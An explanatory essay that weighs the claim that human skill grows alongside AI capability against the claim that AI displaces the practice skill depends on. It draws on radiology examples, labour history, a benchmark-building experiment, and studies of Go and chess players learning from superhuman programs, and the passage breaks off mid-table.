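# Does Human Skill Rise with AI Capability? The Co-Improvement Thesis and Its Evidence

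## Four kinds of skill in AI-assisted work and how each is measured

The co-improvement thesis is that a person's skill grows as the AI system they work with improves. The opposing displacement thesis is that a better system removes the practice human skill depends on, so that skill falls or never forms. Both depend on what "skill" means, and in AI-assisted work the word covers at least four different things.

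Suppose a radiologist works with an AI system that suggests a diagnosis for each scan. Her *unaided skill* is how well she reads scans without the system. *Assisted performance* is how well she and the system read scans together. Her *skill at using AI* is how well she chooses which scans to run through the system, gives it background information, and combines its suggestions with her own impressions. Her *oversight skill* is how well she tells the system's good readings from its bad ones and acts accordingly.

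Now the hospital buys a much better system. The readings improve, and she soon learns to get more out of it. But she reads fewer scans on her own, so her unaided skill declines, and because the system is seldom wrong, she stops checking its suggestions carefully. Two of the four kinds of skill have risen and the other two have fallen. She might instead study the suggestions, learn patterns she used to miss, and improve on all four.

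Part of this distinction dates from 1991, when Salomon, Perkins and Globerson's *Partners in Cognition* separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with the machine, from effects *of* it, which carry over to work without the machine. Skill at using AI has been studied only more recently. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a chatbot. They used a statistical model to score each person separately on solving alone and solving with AI, adjusting for the difficulty of each problem. The two scores measure different abilities, since people who are good at working out what someone else knows did better with the AI but no better alone. Strong solo solvers still had the best results overall.

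### A worked example

Suppose the radiologist reads 100 difficult scans, each with one correct diagnosis out of many. She gets 50 right on her own and 80 right with the AI. A year later, on 100 new scans of equal difficulty, she gets 45 right on her own and 90 right with the AI, which its maker has since updated. Which of the four kinds of skill rose?

Her assisted performance rose by 10 points, and her unaided skill fell by 5. A manager who sees only the finished readings would correctly say that she has improved, while an examiner who tests her without the AI would correctly say that she has got worse.

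Her skill at using AI may have risen or fallen. The gap between her assisted and unaided scores grew from 30 points to 45, but a better system could widen that gap even if she used it as before. To find out, a tester would have to hold the system fixed, for instance by giving her last year's version again.

Oversight skill depends on something the four scores leave out, namely how often the AI is right by itself. Suppose it got 70 of the first 100 scans right alone, and suppose she never overrules a correct reading. Then she corrected 10 of its 30 errors. Here are two ways in which she could have reached 90 a year later:

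| | At the start | A year later, case A | A year later, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, scans right | 70 | 88 | 84 |
| AI errors | 30 | 12 | 16 |
| Errors she corrects | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Radiologist and AI together | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Share of errors corrected | 33% | 17% | 38% |

In case A, the share of errors she corrects falls by half, and in case B it rises slightly. Her own scores are 45 and 90 in both cases.

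Researchers who want to measure oversight skill therefore need to know when the AI was wrong and what the person thought before seeing its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people handle AI advice. In most of them, participants give an answer, see the AI's advice and then decide again. This yields two scores. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both scores exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because that agreement may be coincidence.

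Simpler measures don't isolate a person's skill at detecting AI errors. Final accuracy combines the person's judgement with the AI's, how often people follow advice ignores whether the advice was good, and trust ratings measure an attitude. Counting the errors a person catches can also mislead, because someone who flags everything catches every error. For this reason, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use two quantities from signal detection theory: sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias, which is how readily the person reports one on given evidence.

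Asking people how good they are with AI does not measure their skill well either. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three comparisons of self-rated and tested AI literacy, covering 2,765 people, and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. All three comparisons come from one research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere, but the result does not support using self-ratings in place of a test.

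Existing tests also lag behind the way people now work. *Human–AI Coevolution* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI use into phases by how much people delegate. Someone who asks a chatbot questions has to judge the answers, while someone who hands a whole job to an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, has to supervise its work. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers all of this supervision, from setting permissions to recovering from a failed run and checking that the work is finished.

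### The unaided test

Most of the evidence on unaided skill comes from the *unaided test*, in which people take a test without AI after a period of using it, and researchers compare their results with a control group's or with their own earlier scores. In the full version, everyone first takes a baseline test without AI. Some people then work with AI for minutes or months while a control group does the same work without it. Finally, everyone works on new problems of the same kind without AI. The change from baseline shows whether people gained or lost skill, and the difference between the groups shows how much of that change is due to the AI.

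Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, ran the whole sequence in about an hour with 124 adults, who had to put six objects in order from a set of clues. During the middle phase, some of them could spend points to have an always-correct simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 in the group where help required more points, and by 1.32 in the group where it required fewer.

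Without the control group, a researcher would have seen only a sizable gain after cheap AI help. Compared with the control group, the gain looks smaller than practice alone would have produced, but with about forty people per group, chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten. No group got worse on average. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) emphasizes that a group can score below its comparison group without having declined from its own starting point.

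Scores earned while using AI don't isolate a person's skill, because both the person and the system affect them. When Wu and colleagues predicted final unaided scores from scores in the middle phase, they overestimated the people who had used AI and underestimated those who had not. Larger samples don't solve this problem. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations and contain the tasks and the outputs, but not whether the user could later do the task alone. Controlled experiments measure that, but rarely on more than about a thousand people.

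Trattner adds several requirements to the basic design. The final test should use new items, or it may only measure memory for old answers. It should come after a delay, because a short-lived effect can look like learning. The study should also have two comparison groups, one that practises the same task without AI and one that does something unrelated, since AI users may well do better than the unrelated-task group but worse than the group that practised.

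He also warns against reading too much into the drop when the AI is removed. In the worked example, that drop is 45 points at the end of the year, from 90 to 45. It measures what the AI contributes that day, not the radiologist's loss of unaided skill over the year, which is 5 points.

A *randomised trial* assigns people at random to an AI group or a control group, so that only the AI or chance can make the groups differ. A *before-and-after study* compares people or workplaces before and after the AI arrived. It is often the only practical design in a working hospital, but anything else that changed in the meantime can also produce a difference. For example, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a much-discussed study of colonoscopy, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths doctors find.

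An *effect size in standard deviations* expresses a difference as a multiple of the typical spread of scores within a group, so results from an exam marked out of 100 can be compared with results from a puzzle timed in seconds. If radiologists' scores have a typical spread of 10 points, a fall of 5 points is half a standard deviation. Fan's survey includes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. It also includes a set of trials by Liu and colleagues in which access lowered them by about 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user would be at roughly the 61st percentile of the control group after the gain and the 34th after the loss.

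### Losing a skill and never gaining it

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person already had. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) discusses both in medicine, along with *mis-skilling*, in which a clinician adopts the AI's errors or biases.

Deskilling and never-skilling require different evidence. An expert who loses skill falls below their own earlier unaided score. A trainee has no such score to fall from and will probably improve during training with or without AI, so a before-and-after comparison can show steady progress even when never-skilling is under way. Detecting never-skilling requires a comparison with trainees who learned without the AI, which nobody in medicine has yet made properly. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports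 that the doctors who described the problem in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 acknowledged having no direct evidence from medical training.

One person can face both risks at once. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a clinician with long general experience who meets a condition they hardly know. They are a learner with that condition, and AI can stop them from learning about it just as it can stop a student.

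Much seems to depend on how people use the AI. In *substitute use* the AI does the thinking, while in *complement use* the person does the thinking and asks the AI for explanations, hints or checks. Two programmers might hand in the same working function, one by pasting the assignment into a chatbot and copying the result, the other by writing a draft, asking the AI why it failed on empty input and fixing it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) argues that the central difficulty in judging skill from finished work is that both kinds of use produce polished output as long as the AI is available.

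Researchers can partly measure skill by recording how people work. Wu and colleagues measured the share of time that people spent on a puzzle before asking for help. A larger share went with larger gains in skill, but the number of requests was not detectably related to those gains after controlling for that share and initial ability. Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, read the conversations of people who played board-game puzzles with a chat assistant and then without it. Thinking aloud to the assistant correlated with better unaided play afterwards (0.36), and asking outright for the solution correlated with worse play (−0.22). However, participants in both studies chose how to use the help, so the people who like to reason things through might have done well anyway.

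### Two hard cases

Someone who could once do long division quickly and now uses a calculator has lost a skill. By the definition above, this is deskilling even if nobody minds, but the definition doesn't settle whether the loss matters.

The classroom evidence on calculators is mostly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pooled the results of 79 and 54 studies and found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Loveless, writing for Brookings, calls the support for calculators in teaching "qualified" but agrees that the research generally finds no harm to paper-and-pencil skills.

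Checking a tool's answers is a separate skill. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave college students wrong calculator answers. According to Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors*, 47 per cent showed no suspicion when the calculator gave the age in 1994 of a woman born in 1945 as 114. An incentive for good performance raised overall accuracy but did not make students more suspicious. Students with better numeracy were more likely to notice the errors. So a person can probably give up long division without losing much, but not the number sense needed to see that 114 is wrong. Losing a skill that nobody needs for its own sake still matters if another skill depends on it.

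Whether AI will turn out like the calculator is an open question. Calculators took over arithmetic and left people to decide what to calculate and what the result meant. Margondai and colleagues observe that generative AI can take over composing the thought itself. This is a reason to expect a different outcome, but that expectation is still a hypothesis with limited support.

The other hard case is a person who will never again work without the AI. If that is the radiologist's future, her unaided score of 45 describes a situation that will not arise, but it may still matter alongside the 90 if it reflects her ability to catch the AI's errors. Yao grants that the loss of routine skill looks benign if AI is always available and reliable, but objects that AI makes errors on tasks beyond its capabilities and that catching them takes human expertise. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses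 a mathematical model which assumes that a worker's ability to verify AI output rises with the worker's own skill, and that a worker with no skill does no better than a coin toss. That assumption need not hold everywhere, since plenty of editors can spot a bad novel without being able to write a good one. Where it fails, researchers can test oversight directly by inserting known errors among the AI's readings.

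Under either possibility, the 90 does not measure the radiologist herself. In case A of the table, a colleague who signed every AI reading without looking at it would have improved from 70 to 88 over the same year, more than she did.

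## The co-improvement thesis and the displacement thesis, premise by premise

The idea that people and computers could think better together dates from the early decades of computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) compared this partnership to the one between the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without a wasp to pollinate it, and the wasp, which cannot eat without the tree. People would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle rare cases that nobody had programmed for. Computers would do the routine work in between.

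Licklider had reason to think there was plenty of routine work. In 1957 he recorded his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think: looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He once spent several hours putting six experiments on speech into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He expected the partnership to do intellectual work much better than a person alone. He estimated that this period would last 15 years, but said it might be 10 or 500. After that, he thought machines might outdo people at most intellectual work. He did not claim that the people would become more skilled.

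Two years later the engineer Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, also considered training. He treated a person at work as part of a system that also includes tools, language, methods and the training needed to use them, and he argued that a change in one part can lead to changes in the others. His example was a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts with a pen-like reader. Its owner could write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, handle more complicated arguments, and might develop new ways of keeping files to go with them. Engelbart also tested a worse tool by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and he suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have developed quite differently.

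This comes closer to the co-improvement thesis, because the person has to learn new things as the tools change. But Engelbart said that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system, and that he was not trying to increase "native human intelligence". He also did not expect people to keep up with their tools unaided. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Advancing on the Co-Evolution Frontier*, human practices generally adapt much more slowly than tools, and there is a serious risk of "de-augmentation" if nobody speeds up that adaptation.

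The term "co-improvement" comes from Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta's AI laboratory, in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They define it as a collaboration in which humans and AI each improve the other's ability and understanding over time, and offer it as an alternative to self-improving AI, which would do the research needed to improve itself without people. They expect co-improvement to be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people can steer the research.

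The position paper's practical proposals are mostly about the AI. It calls for developers to build benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for how well an AI collaborates on research, and then to train systems to do better on them. It proposes no matching test for the people and contains no data on human skill. It also predicts that AI will outpace people in more and more respects, which makes it harder to see what human improvement would consist of.

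### Three versions of the thesis

The weak version of the co-improvement thesis is that assisted performance rises as the AI improves. The middle version adds that unaided skill rises too. The strong version adds that oversight skill keeps pace with the AI. Licklider needed only the weak version. Weston and Foerster's definition, which mentions human ability and understanding, seems to require at least the middle version.

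Even the weak version can fail. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), 35 teams of students wrote one-page research proposals, some working with AI and some only with each other. Human reviewers rated the two groups' proposals almost equally, and both groups improved when they revised their work a week later. The study compared AI with a human partner, so AI might still help someone who would otherwise work alone. The two kinds of team also worked on the same research question in only one case out of 20. Unlike the human reviewers, GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals higher scores, so a measured rise in assisted performance can come from the choice of judge.

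### Four premises of the strong version

The strong version depends on four premises:

1. A better system offers more to learn from.
2. People using it at work do the thinking through which they learn.
3. Skill gained, and skill already held, survives while the AI does more of the work.
4. The ability to check AI work rises as fast as the work becomes harder to check.

The middle version needs only the first three premises. The weak version needs none, since an AI that did everything would raise output even if nobody learned anything.

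**More to learn from.** In case A of the radiologist example, the updated system could show her the right answer on 18 more scans than before. If it also marked the relevant region and gave a reason, she might learn a pattern she could use on other scans, and not just the diagnosis for that one. An upgrade that only makes the system faster would teach her nothing extra. The system could also be too far ahead for her to learn from it. Engelbart held that people learn in small steps, each of which depends on earlier ones.

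Researchers could test this premise by giving similar people AI systems of different ability, having everyone study the output equally hard, and then testing them all without AI. If the people with the better systems learned no more than the others, the premise would be false for that task.

**Doing the thinking.** Someone with an excellent teacher can still copy the answers. The premise concerns ordinary work under deadlines, so a laboratory study that requires people to explain their reasoning can't establish it. Evidence against it would combine records of normal work in which most people let the AI do the thinking with unaided tests on which those people gained less than colleagues who had done the work themselves. That evidence would be stronger if people let the AI do more of the thinking as the systems improved.

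Licklider's diary is relevant to this premise. If 85 per cent of technical work is preparation that teaches nothing, AI can take it over without reducing what people learn. He evidently thought the preparation taught him nothing, since the relations were "obvious at once" when he had plotted the graphs. But someone who plots several hundred graphs may learn to recognise a suspicious one. Much of the disagreement between the co-improvement and displacement theses is about how much routine work also serves as practice, which surely differs between jobs.

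**Keeping the skill.** The radiologist could learn a rare pattern from the AI while getting worse at the common ones she no longer reads herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar worry about plant operators in 1983, and economists have since modelled skill as growing with practice and declining with disuse.

A test at the end of a single session is weak evidence for or against this premise. The premise would fail if experienced people who used AI for months then scored lower without it than they had before, while comparable colleagues who didn't use AI held steady. It would also fail for learners if skills they gained with AI faded faster than skills others gained through ordinary practice.

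The premise that checking keeps pace compares two rates, so it can be false even if nobody loses any skill. In case A, the share of the AI's errors that the radiologist corrected fell by half. Her checking failed to keep up, whether she had stopped looking carefully or the obvious errors had gone, leaving ones that would have fooled her a year earlier too.

Her patients were still better off, because the number of wrong readings that got past both her and the AI fell from 20 to 10. So if the premise is false, the human check adds less protection, but a better AI does not necessarily do more harm. The weaker check is most worrying where one missed error can do great harm. Researchers could refute the premise by repeating the test with inserted errors on successive systems, using errors as hard to spot as each system's real ones. If regular users became less able to tell good output from bad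 with each new system, their oversight skill would be falling behind.

### The displacement thesis

The displacement thesis starts from the fact that skill needs practice. As a system gets better at a task, people hand over more of it and are left to watch, approve and repair the occasional failure. If that gives them less practice than the work it replaced, experts get worse and beginners never become experts. This can happen without anyone intending it, even while output rises.

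The premise about the work that remains for people is the most open to challenge, because that work might be harder than the old work and teach more. The displacement thesis would be hard to defend if regular AI users matched or beat comparable colleagues on unaided tests year after year, and harder still if users of the best systems scored highest.

*Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), by the American Marxist Harry Braverman, is the classic account of how factory and office work loses its skill. Braverman began with Frederick Taylor, the engineer whose "scientific management" moved the planning of work from the shop floor to a separate department. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full possibilities only when almost all the machines were run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who were therefore cheaper. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution,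 in which managers and engineers understand the process and workers carry out steps without knowing the reasons for them.

Braverman relied on James Bright's several years of research on automated plants to show how the machines themselves affected skill. Bright ranked machinery on 17 levels, from hand work to machines that adjust their own actions. The skill a job demanded followed a curve that Bright called a hump. It rose over the first four levels. A metalworker who swapped a file for a power tool, for example, had to know how to set up and guide a more complex machine. On levels 5 to 8 some demands still rose, but Bright judged that skill fell overall. At the top six levels the operator had become "a sort of watchman".

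If AI follows a similar curve, each thesis could be right at a different time. A moderately capable system would leave its users with harder and more instructive work. A much more capable one would do that work too, so results from one generation of AI would be a poor guide to the next.

Braverman also answered the claim that modern industry was making workers more skilled on average. An average, he wrote, can hide a growing gap between engineers and everyone else. Some of the apparent rise in skill also came from the way the US census classified jobs. It counted people who operated machines as "semi-skilled", so when trucks replaced horse-drawn wagons, semi-skilled drivers replaced unskilled teamsters in the statistics. Braverman saw little reason to think that driving a truck takes more skill than managing a team of horses.

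However, most of his own evidence concerns only the skill that a job demands. In a coal-tar distillery in Lyon, the time needed to train a good distiller fell from about six months to three weeks. This shows that the job became easier to learn, but not whether any experienced distiller forgot how to do it the old way.

The same ambiguity appears in current research. Crowston and Bolici reviewed 12 studies in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* and classed seven as showing deskilling, mostly because the AI helped less skilled workers more than highly skilled ones. In one of the studies, 50 non-programmers used AI to reproduce a web page, and 95 per cent finished in about the same time as professional programmers. The task now required less skill, which could well reduce what programmers earn. But the programmers might have been as skilled as ever, and only testing them without AI could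 show otherwise.

Braverman blamed the loss of skill on how capitalist firms used better machines, and did not think the machines had to cause it. He believed that a small group of workers with engineering knowledge could run an automatic factory and share the routine tasks. The displacement thesis goes further, since on that view the loss of practice is enough to lower skill, whoever owns the machine.

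### Zuboff's case for upskilling

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, was more hopeful about computers. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) drew on a five-year study of eight organisations, according to Publishers Weekly's review. She observed that a computer that automates a process also produces data about it, which lets people see things that used to be hidden. She called this second effect *informating*.

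Crowston and Bolici describe a paper mill where automation let production workers control more of the process than the single functions they had run before, and they began to do some of their managers' work. Zuboff calls the kind of ability such workers need intellective skill. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, divides it into abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. A worker has to infer from figures on a screen what the machinery is doing, then decide how to respond.

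Zuboff did not think this would happen by itself. She also found that the rules built into software could replace workers' discretion. In *The Emperor's New Information Economy* (1996), she wrote that earlier machines had tended to simplify work, while informating technology often made it more intellectually demanding at every level. To benefit, a firm had to open its information to everyone, teach people to use it and give them the authority to act on it. Most firms that had reorganised by then had done none of this. She predicted that the managerial hierarchy as people knew it would be gone in about 25 years, but that time has passed and the hierarchy is still in place. Zuboff's own website quotes the scholar Jannis Kallinikos on the "rather disappointing outcome", in which automation eroded the promise of a more open workplace.

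Braverman and Zuboff therefore agreed that machines could support more skilled work, and that whether they did depended largely on how the workplace was organised. They disagreed about what firms would choose. Zuboff expected competition to reward firms that shared knowledge, while Braverman thought employers gained too much from cheap labour and central control to share it.

Generative AI complicates the case for co-improvement. The computers Zuboff studied displayed data and left much of the interpretation to people, who developed new skills by doing it. A current AI system can also interpret the data and write the recommendation. Her findings still support the premise that a better system can give people more to learn from. They give less support to the premise that people will do the thinking, because the people in her study did not have the option of leaving it to the software.

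### What people added in Meta's benchmark experiment

In October 2026 a team at Meta that included Weston published *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on what people contribute when AI does research. The team had an AI agent build benchmarks for other AI research agents, a procedure they call AutoBenchmark. A useful benchmark has to be hard, but low scores alone don't show that it is useful, because an impossible task or a faulty answer key also produces them.

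The agent, which ran on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, wrote ten tasks and a scoring method. AI models then attempted the tasks, and AI judges checked whether the tasks were valid, correct, feasible and useful. The agent revised the benchmark over ten rounds, always building on the hardest version the judges had accepted.

The researchers varied how much direction people gave. In one run the agent had none and chose its own subject. In others it received a single sentence about what to test, or a detailed specification along with source material that a person had selected. Two of the subjects were Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether an AI can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's objection, and Graveyard Bench, which tests whether it can avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed. Finally, the researchers gave the best version of each benchmark to Claude Opus 5,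 a model that had taken no part in building any of them. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark:

| Subject | No human direction | One sentence | Detailed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | 98.0 | | |
| Rebuttal Bench | | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | | 90.7 | 84.4 |

Claude Opus 5 got almost everything right on the benchmark the agent built alone. Detailed direction made the other two benchmarks harder than a one-sentence instruction did, by 17.2 points on Rebuttal Bench and 6.3 on Graveyard Bench.

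The 98.0 comes from a single run on a different subject, which partly explains why it differs from the other scores. The detailed specifications also came with selected sources, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. With only ten tasks per benchmark, small differences mean little.

In a cleaner test, the agent was building a benchmark about bugs that quietly worsen the training of an AI model, and it had stopped making progress after five rounds. The researchers then split the run in two. One copy of the agent continued alone, while the other received three instructions from people: to set jobs lasting several hours, to use complete original files instead of excerpts, and to grade a repair by whether it fixed the faulty behaviour. The instructions led to a benchmark that was harder for Muse Spark, which scored 64.2 on the best version from that branch and 88.1 on the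 best version from the other. Because the subject, the agent and the sources were the same in both branches, this is good evidence that the advice helped, though it is still one run.

In late 2026, people could still improve the AI's work, at least on this kind of task, by being specific about what to test and how. Li and colleagues expect this pattern to change as models get better. Nobody tested the people before or after, so we don't know whether they became more skilled.

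The result is consistent with both theses. A supporter of co-improvement would expect researchers to get better at designing benchmarks by directing agents like this one. A supporter of displacement would reply that the researchers were drawing on expertise from building benchmarks by hand, which newcomers may never get the chance to do. To find out who is right, someone would have to test researchers without AI help, comparing those who had directed agents for a year with those who had kept building benchmarks by hand.

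## Learning from a machine that plays better than any human: Go and chess

The premise that a better system gives people more to learn from is most likely to hold in board games. Go and chess programs play far better than any human, and professionals train with them. Tournaments ban the programs during play, so every tournament game tests the players' unaided skill, and databases record the moves of games going back decades.

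Go programs also went from weak to strong suddenly. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more territory. Before 2016, Go programs played like amateurs. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, although Lee had expected to win all five. In February 2017, an update to the program Leela gave the public its first access to superhuman play, and professionals soon relied on such programs for training.

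### Seventy years of Go moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used the superhuman Go program KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They included only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo can evaluate moves from 1950 and 2020 by the same standard.

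For each position, KataGo picked the best move. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player made, using 10,000 simulated game patterns per decision. The *decision quality index* is 100 minus the difference between the two chances in percentage points. If the player's chance of winning is 55 per cent after KataGo's move and 52 per cent after the player's own move, the index for the player's move is 97.

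The index stayed almost flat from 1950 to 2016, although the researchers had expected professionals to improve over that period. After 2016 and 2017 it rose sharply, and the rise remained when the researchers compared players with their own earlier play. The rise was about 0.6 points for most moves. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains could add up to roughly 18 points of winning chance against an opponent who had not improved.

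Players also got better at playing novel moves. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that led to a sequence nobody in their records had played before. Before superhuman programs appeared, these moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, but afterwards they scored only about 0.09 lower. Players also began to make them earlier in the game.

### Did the players just memorise the machine's moves?

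A professional who memorized a program's openings would score higher on the index without understanding Go any better. Shin and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

They began by removing every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The remaining moves showed a similar rise in quality. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, where players could hardly have memorised the best reply, because by move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence new to the records. Finally, they looked at the moves players made just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line. These replies had improved too, although a memorised sequence is of little use at that point.

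The researchers also checked whether the new ideas came from the machine. They had a program play against itself, added 600,000 of its moves to the records as if they dated from just before 2016, and recounted the novel moves. Human moves that copied those games would no longer count as novel, yet the rise in novelty hardly changed.

None of these checks fully rules out memorisation. The first would miss a player who had memorised a program's second-best move, or the top-ranked move of a program other than KataGo. A whole board position can also be new even though one corner contains a pattern the player has studied many times. The researchers conclude only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, and their results support that.

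### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

The rise began when the programs arrived, but players might also have started to practise more around then, or to cheat. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) includes a case of AI-aided cheating in a match between professionals. The blogger Karlsson considered whether cheating explains the trend and judged that it doesn't seem common enough.

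Better evidence comes from a comparison with players who had no access to the programs. South Korea requires men to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, which cut some professionals off from AI while others were training with it. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) found that decision quality rose significantly among the players with access but not among those without it. The soldiers presumably had less time for Go of any kind, so the programs may not account for the whole difference. But a general change in professional Go would probably have affected both groups.

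The same study suggests that players' improvement depends on what the machine shows them. Players could see AlphaGo's moves in 2016, but they improved only later, when they could use programs that displayed more of the calculation behind a move. These programs list several candidate moves, with a winning chance for each and the replies the program predicts. Karlsson doubts that seeing this "reasoning" explains the later improvement. The programs do not explain in words why a move is good, so players have to work that out themselves.

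### How much professionals gained, and from which programs

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) covers a shorter period in more detail. It uses the program Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela Zero's release in 2017, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards this gap was 0.756 points smaller, a drop of nearly a third. The number of serious errors, meaning moves that lowered the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, also fell by about a third.

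Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professional play after the release of a weaker program, Crazy Stone, in 2015. It had an *Elo rating* just under 2,000, while the best humans were at about 3,800. Elo ratings rise with wins and fall with losses, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent. This is their most useful result for the premise, because it suggests that having a machine to practise with was not enough, and that professionals gained only once they could learn something new from it.

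There is no clean control group here either, since every professional could use the new programs and nobody recorded who did. The researchers instead compared groups that probably used them to different degrees. Players under about 27 improved more than older ones, and players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. We would expect both differences if the programs caused the improvement.

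The effect also faded as games went on. Over the first 30 moves, younger players' improvement exceeded older players' by 0.203 points a move, but over the first 180 moves the difference was only 0.050. Choi and colleagues suggest that AI helps most in the opening, where possible moves are more numerous and harder to judge. Another reason may be that openings recur from game to game, so players are more likely to meet positions they have studied.

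Go openings changed a great deal. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up between 8 and 13 per cent of those played. After the new programs arrived, their share reached 37 per cent. The new patterns were better balanced between the two sides than the old ones, but players chose from a much narrower set, and the top professionals converged on it most.

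This is compatible with the rise in novelty. Players dropped inherited sequences, which made their games new, but many adopted the same replacements. It also suggests that players relied heavily on memory in the opening, whatever else they learned. During games, they spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they could not prepare at home.

### Chess computers and the players they helped

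Chess machines improved gradually, so researchers can compare what people learned from weak and strong ones. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had practically no access to them until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this delay to compare Western European and Soviet players. Its data cover about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

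Western and Soviet players had developed similarly before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the gap disappeared after Soviet players got chess computers too. Access to the computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points on average, which is a difference in level and not a gain repeated every year. It would lift a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 per cent to about 51.6.

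The study recorded only where players lived, so its average includes people who owned no chess computer. The effect of training with one was therefore probably larger. Only players weaker than the best machine on sale at the time gained, so the machines could help amateurs at first and much stronger players later. The premise predicts this pattern, which also matches Crazy Stone's failure to help Go professionals.

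Players with few chances to meet human opponents gained the most from chess computers, which could replace a missing training partner. But humans sometimes blunder badly when they lose concentration, and the computers seldom did, so players training against them had little chance to practise exploiting such mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers were worse at turning an opponent's blunder into a win, even though they had improved overall.

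Stronger machines had a less clear effect on the best chess players. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed 11.6 million moves from games involving each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors from 1985 to 2021. The best players mostly improved steadily. Juniors improved quickly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived together. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s, which use the same kind of learning as AlphaGo, produced no comparable jump among the best players.

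Go professionals improved suddenly, but elite chess players did not. One likely reason is that chess players had already been studying with superhuman engines for more than a decade, while Go professionals went from programs too weak to learn from to programs that could correct almost any of their moves. If that is right, people gain most when a machine first overtakes them and less from its later improvements, which would be a problem for the co-improvement thesis.

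### Teaching grandmasters new ideas from AlphaZero

People might still learn more from a stronger machine if they could extract what it has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of internal activity associated with particular plans. They kept only the patterns that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that helped a second AI program that had not already learned the plan.

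The researchers then chose chess positions that illustrated each plan and gave them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters first tried to find the best move on their own. They next saw AlphaZero's moves for the same positions, along with its main calculations, and finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same plans. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The study reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

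| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
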